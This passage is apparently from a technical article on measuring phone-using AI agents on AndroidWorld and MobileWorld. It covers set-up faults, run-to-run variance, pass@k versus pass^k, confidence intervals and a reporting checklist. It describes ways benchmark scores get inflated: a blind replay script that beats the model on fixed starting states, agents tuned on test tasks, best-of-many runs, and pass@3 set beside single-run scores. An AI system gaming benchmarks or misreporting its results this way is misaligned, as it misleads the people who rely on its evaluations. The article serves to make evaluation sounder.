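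### Set-up faults that look like agent failures

For some tasks, AndroidWorld's set-up code creates contacts by filling in the phone's contact form and tapping Save after one second. If the form is still sliding into place, the tap can miss and the contact won't exist. An agent that needs the contact to send a text can then fail because of the set-up error. Favreau and colleagues lengthened the delay to three seconds and checked for the contacts before the agent's first action.

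Another fault is that two agents given the same tasks in a different order can face different tests. Some tasks clear the phone's storage, which also deletes the offline map in the navigation app OsmAnd. Later map tasks on the same phone start without the map unless the agent has downloaded it again. In Minitap's tests, about 55 of 72 map runs on cloud emulators came after such a deletion.

The test software can also interfere with the grader. Minitap's agent controls the phone through a program that emptied the list of on-screen elements one checker reads. As a result, the task of filling in a new contact without saving it scored 0 whatever the agent did. The team fixed the problem and repeated every run of that task.

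Failures caused by a slow computer are harder to identify. Favreau and colleagues repeated 250 runs that had been done on an overloaded machine. Fourteen changed from failure to success and seven from success to failure, a net gain of 2.8 percentage points. That gain is small enough to be due to chance, and the seven new failures show that some results would have changed on any repeat.

Repeating runs can inflate a score if a team looks for set-up faults only among its failures, because each repeat gives the agent another chance to pass while lucky passes stay in the results. The team should decide beforehand which faults justify a repeat and apply the same rule to passes and failures. Minitap's contact check is a good example because it discards a run before the agent has done anything.

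### Real phones and emulators without full access

Minitap ran most of its final test away from AndroidWorld's standard emulator:

| Where | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud emulators, Android 14 | 87 | Minitap's usual set-up |
| Six Pixel 7 phones, Android 17 | 16 | Eleven tasks need a clock that the tester can set, and five need real Bluetooth |
| Standard emulator, Android 13 | 13 | Text messages need an emulated modem, the camera app's reset needs full access, and four other checks don't work on the cloud emulators |

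The tester doesn't have full control of Android on the cloud emulators or the phones, so AndroidWorld's checkers can't open an app's private folder in the usual way. The team therefore replaced each app's digital signature with the team's own, leaving the code unchanged. Android then allowed a helper app with the same signature to run commands as if it were the original app, so the set-up code could write test data and the checkers could read the results.

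The workaround didn't work for built-in apps such as Chrome and Settings, which the team couldn't re-sign, so those apps could keep traces of earlier tasks, such as the last open page. The cloud emulators also show the current date, so the team wrote the date in full ("October 16 2023") in 12 questions where AndroidWorld might use "tomorrow". The right answer stays the same, but the agent no longer has to work out the date.

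A task can also be impossible in a new environment, as the paused-stopwatch task was on the cloud emulators. This lowered every early score on the 90 cloud tasks by 1.1 points. Favreau and colleagues left the task in those results and disclosed the problem.

In the final test, the agent succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the phones and 99.2% on the cloud emulators. The two groups had no tasks in common, so the gap doesn't show that real phones are harder. Running the same tasks in both places would show whether they are. The phones had no SIM card, so the test couldn't include calls or texts over a real network.

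### How much scores vary between runs

AndroidWorld's original agent, M3A with the model GPT-4 Turbo, scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three random seeds in 2024. If an agent has a 29% chance of passing each of 116 tasks, luck alone typically moves its score by about four points in either direction, so this spread is not surprising.

Rawles and colleagues also ran selected tasks 20 times each, first with one seed and then with different ones. With the single seed, the agent failed to add or edit items and rarely deleted them. With different seeds, it often succeeded at the same kinds of task. Testing with only the first seed would have made the agent look incapable of them.

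Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. *AndroidFlux* ran each of six models four times with the same seeds, app versions and starting snapshot. Two models got the same total every time, while Qwen3-VL-8B's score ranged from 51.7% to 56.9%. The paper gives several reasons. A screenshot may capture the screen while it is changing, and recently used apps and files appear in a different order after earlier tasks. Some checkers are sensitive to elapsed time. When a server handles several requests together, tiny differences in its arithmetic can change the model's output.

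### When another team gets a much lower score

Some differences are far too large for these causes to explain. AndroidFlux tested 18 models and agents both directly on an emulator and in Docker, a tool that packages software so it runs the same way on different computers. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B passed 56 of the 116 tasks on the emulator (48.28%) but 27 in Docker (23.28%).

Docker doesn't seem to make the tasks twice as hard. Twelve of the 18 scored lower there and six scored higher, with a median loss of four tasks. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B also passed 56 tasks on the emulator, but it passed 63 in Docker. AndroidFlux gives reasons for variation between repeated Docker runs, but those runs differed by at most 5.17 points, so the reasons don't explain a loss of 25 points. The cause could be specific to the larger model's set-up, such as a fault in how the server ran it or how the test software read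 its replies. Until someone finds the cause, neither score is a reliable measure of the larger model.

The developers of the agent FinalRun reported 97.4%, and AndroidFlux measured 71.55% in Docker. A more likely explanation for this gap is that the two scores describe different systems. AndroidFlux describes its version as M3A with added knowledge about the apps, and ran it with the model Gemini Flash 3.0. The developers may have used a stronger model or different code. The same applies to MobileRun, which scored 81.9% in AndroidFlux with Gemini Flash 3.0 and 100% on the leaderboard with GPT-6 Astra.

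These results show that an agent's name isn't enough to identify what someone tested, though they don't refute the developers' scores. A fair reproduction needs the same code, model, prompts, limits and phone set-up.

### What three runs of the same tasks show

Favreau and colleagues ran their final agent on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks with three seeds that they had chosen in advance and never used in development. It passed 109 tasks every time and seven only some of the time:

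| Task | Seed 71 | Seed 72 | Seed 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a note and text it | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Count to-do items | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Delete several recipes and leave the others | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Send someone an address received by text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Count a week's sports activities | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Find the longest sports activity by distance | Pass | Fail | Pass |
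| Add up the time spent on one sport this week | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The other 109 tasks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Total passed | 114 | 112 | 115 |

Three different scores come from this table:

- The mean success rate is the share of all runs that passed: 341 / 348, or 98.0%.
- Pass@3 is the share of tasks that passed at least once in three runs: 116 / 116, or 100%.
- Pass^3 is the share of tasks that passed all three times: 109 / 116, or 94.0%.

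Each of the seven unreliable tasks failed once. Together they lower the mean by 2 points and pass^3 by 6, but they don't affect pass@3.

The gap grows with the number of runs. If an agent has probability p of completing a task and the runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a task that the agent completes 90% of the time, pass@3 is 99.9% and pass^3 is 72.9%. With ten runs, pass@10 is almost exactly 100% and pass^10 is 35%.

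The mean is the best guide to whether the agent will complete a task when a user asks once. Pass^k is useful for someone who wants to hand over the same chore every week. Pass@k suits cases where someone can try several times and keep only the attempt that worked, which isn't possible on a phone when a failed attempt has already sent a text to the wrong person.

A single run can give a misleading score. Minitap's first version passed 91 tasks (78.4%) with one seed and 102 (87.9%) with another, for a mean of 83.2%. It passed 90.5% of tasks in at least one of the two runs (pass@2) and 75.9% in both (pass^2).

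### How to report the uncertainty

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Favreau and colleagues report an interval of 96.0% to 99.7% for their mean of 98.0%, and one of 89.7% to 97.4% for pass^3.

These intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 116 tasks at random from the original 116, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws runs at random within each task and calculates the score. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

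*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a May 2026 paper from Meta, explains why the program has to draw tasks as well as runs. In the paper's simulations, intervals based on drawing only runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Also drawing different starting conditions, such as the data on the phone, raised this to 56%, and drawing different tasks as well raised it to the intended 95%.

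For a small number of runs of one task, the paper recommends the Wilson interval. If a share p of n runs passed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

half-width = z / (1 + z² / n) × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)

The Wilson interval for three passes in three runs is 44% to 100%. The usual, simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p) / n), gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that three runs leave no uncertainty. A bootstrap has the same problem when there are no failures, so Favreau and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their pass@3 and get 96.8% to 100%.

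The Meta paper also calculates a score for each app and then averages those scores, so an app with one task counts as much as an app with ten. This makes sense for measuring how well an agent copes with different apps, but the result isn't comparable with AndroidWorld's usual average over tasks.

The paper's strongest objection is to pass@k. The researchers recorded successful runs by Gemini 3 Pro on the 96 MobileWorld tasks, then wrote a script that repeated the same taps and typing regardless of what was on the screen. The script scored 41.5%, compared with 32.7% for the model.

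This happened because MobileWorld restores the same starting state every time. If the phone also responds the same way, the script can complete any task that the model completed at least once in k recorded runs. The script's expected score therefore equals the model's pass@k, even though the script can't see the screen or reason.

To prevent this, the researchers recommend varying the data, the apps' appearance and the starting screen independently. A program should check that the task is possible, consistent and not already done in each combination. They built such a benchmark, DigiWorld, with 15 apps. A script that replayed recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.9% on it, while the model itself scored 45.7%.

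AndroidWorld randomizes the values in its tasks, which gives some protection against fixed scripts. A script that types "Call with Anna" fails when the next seed asks for another title, though a script that turns off Wi-Fi could work every time. Pass@k is also useful for showing that a task is possible.

Confidence intervals don't account for a faulty checker or an agent tuned to the benchmark. Minitap's team developed its agent on the benchmark's own task templates, so new seeds test it only on new values. MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short web exercises that the team never used in development, is a better test of general improvement. The changes to the agent raised its score there from 64.1% to about 71%, and the confidence interval for the gain was −0.5 to 14.7 points. The improvement probably carries over to other tasks, but the evidence is weak.

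### The AndroidWorld leaderboard

FluizAI, Kirk Engine, MobileRun, AGI-0 and agent-qa all had scores of 100% on the public AndroidWorld leaderboard on 9 November 2026. Google's Artemis had 99.1%, meaning it missed one task. The human baseline is 80%.

According to Favreau and colleagues, developers reported these scores themselves, and each of the five perfect scores comes from a single trial. AGI-0's 100% appears only in a leaderboard note. According to that note, the company trained its models on AndroidWorld tasks. The company's own October 2025 report gives 97.4%.

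Minitap's results show why a single perfect trial is weak evidence of perfect reliability. Its agent solved every task at least once but never passed all 116 in one run. Suppose an agent passes seven of the tasks two times out of three and always passes the others. It has about a 6% chance of a perfect run. A team that ran it ten times and submitted the best result would have about a 45% chance of reporting 100%. Nothing suggests that the five teams did this, but readers can't rule it out from a single result.

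Minitap's comparison table puts the agent's pass@3 of 100% beside other agents' single-trial scores. The fair figure for that comparison is 98.0%.

The human baseline isn't an upper limit either, because the two engineers who set it lost points mostly through misreadings and small slips. An agent that scores above 80% made fewer mistakes on this test than they did, but it isn't necessarily better than people at using phones.

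The best agents now have almost no room to improve on AndroidWorld. The benchmark can no longer rank them, because a difference of one or two tasks can come from luck, a looser step limit or a disputed checker. It can still show when a new version of an agent has become worse, and single models that work without a larger agent system have more room to improve. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Max at 85.3% and BlueLM-GUI at 84.9%, a gap of less than half a task.

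Researchers can also make the same tasks harder. When Tran and colleagues ran AndroidWorld's contact tasks in different apps, the average success rate was 84.6% in Google Contacts and 9.0% in the hardest alternative. They did not audit the new checkers separately. AndroidFlux tests whether an agent can take over after another agent's mistake. On 80 tasks, its version of FinalRun succeeded 66% of the time from a clean start and 44% after such a mistake. A high AndroidWorld score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar apps or recover from errors.

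### The latest MobileWorld scores

MobileWorld leaves more room for improvement, though scores have risen quickly. The table shows results on the 117 tasks that agents complete through the screen alone. Midscene's score comes from Midscene's *MobileWorld Benchmark Report* (2026), dated 28 July, and the others appear in *Trace2World* (2026), an October paper on training phone agents:

| Agent or model | Success rate |
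|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 82.1% |
| Midscene | 78.6% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 76.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.4% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain. If Qwen-UI-Agent's score comes from one run of each task, its Wilson interval is about 74% to 88%, which includes the next three scores. Since MobileWorld's starting states are fixed, agents' familiarity with the tasks could also explain some of the rise in scores.

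Scores on other parts of MobileWorld should be compared separately. The official leaderboard by Kong and colleagues combines the 117 screen-only tasks with 44 that require the agent to ask the user something and 40 that use outside tools. In *MAPLE*, Wang and colleagues report 60.25% on the first two groups together. Their agent solved 68.2% of the tasks that involve asking the user, so its score on the screen-only tasks, which is the one to compare with the table, must be about 57%.

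### A checklist for reporting a result

- Name the exact version of the agent, every model it uses and any settings that affect their output.
- Give the benchmark version and the number of tasks. List every task left out, with the reason.
- Describe the phone or emulator, including the Android and app versions, the clock, the network and the level of access.
- State the step and time limits, and what counts as a step.
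- List every change to the tasks, set-up code or checkers, and give the score with the original checkers too.
- Choose the final seeds before the test, keep them out of development and publish them.
- Run every task at least three times. Lead with the mean success rate and publish each run's total.
- Give pass^k as a measure of reliability. If pass@k appears as well, label it and never compare it with a single-run score.
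- Include a 95% confidence interval that accounts for differences between tasks as well as between runs.
- Report how many runs had set-up faults, the rule for repeating them and any runs that were discarded.
- Say whether the agent's developers trained or tuned it on the benchmark's tasks, and test it on tasks they didn't use.
- Report unrequested changes, cost and time alongside the success rate.
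- Publish the trajectories and the checker's verdict for every run, so that others can regrade them.
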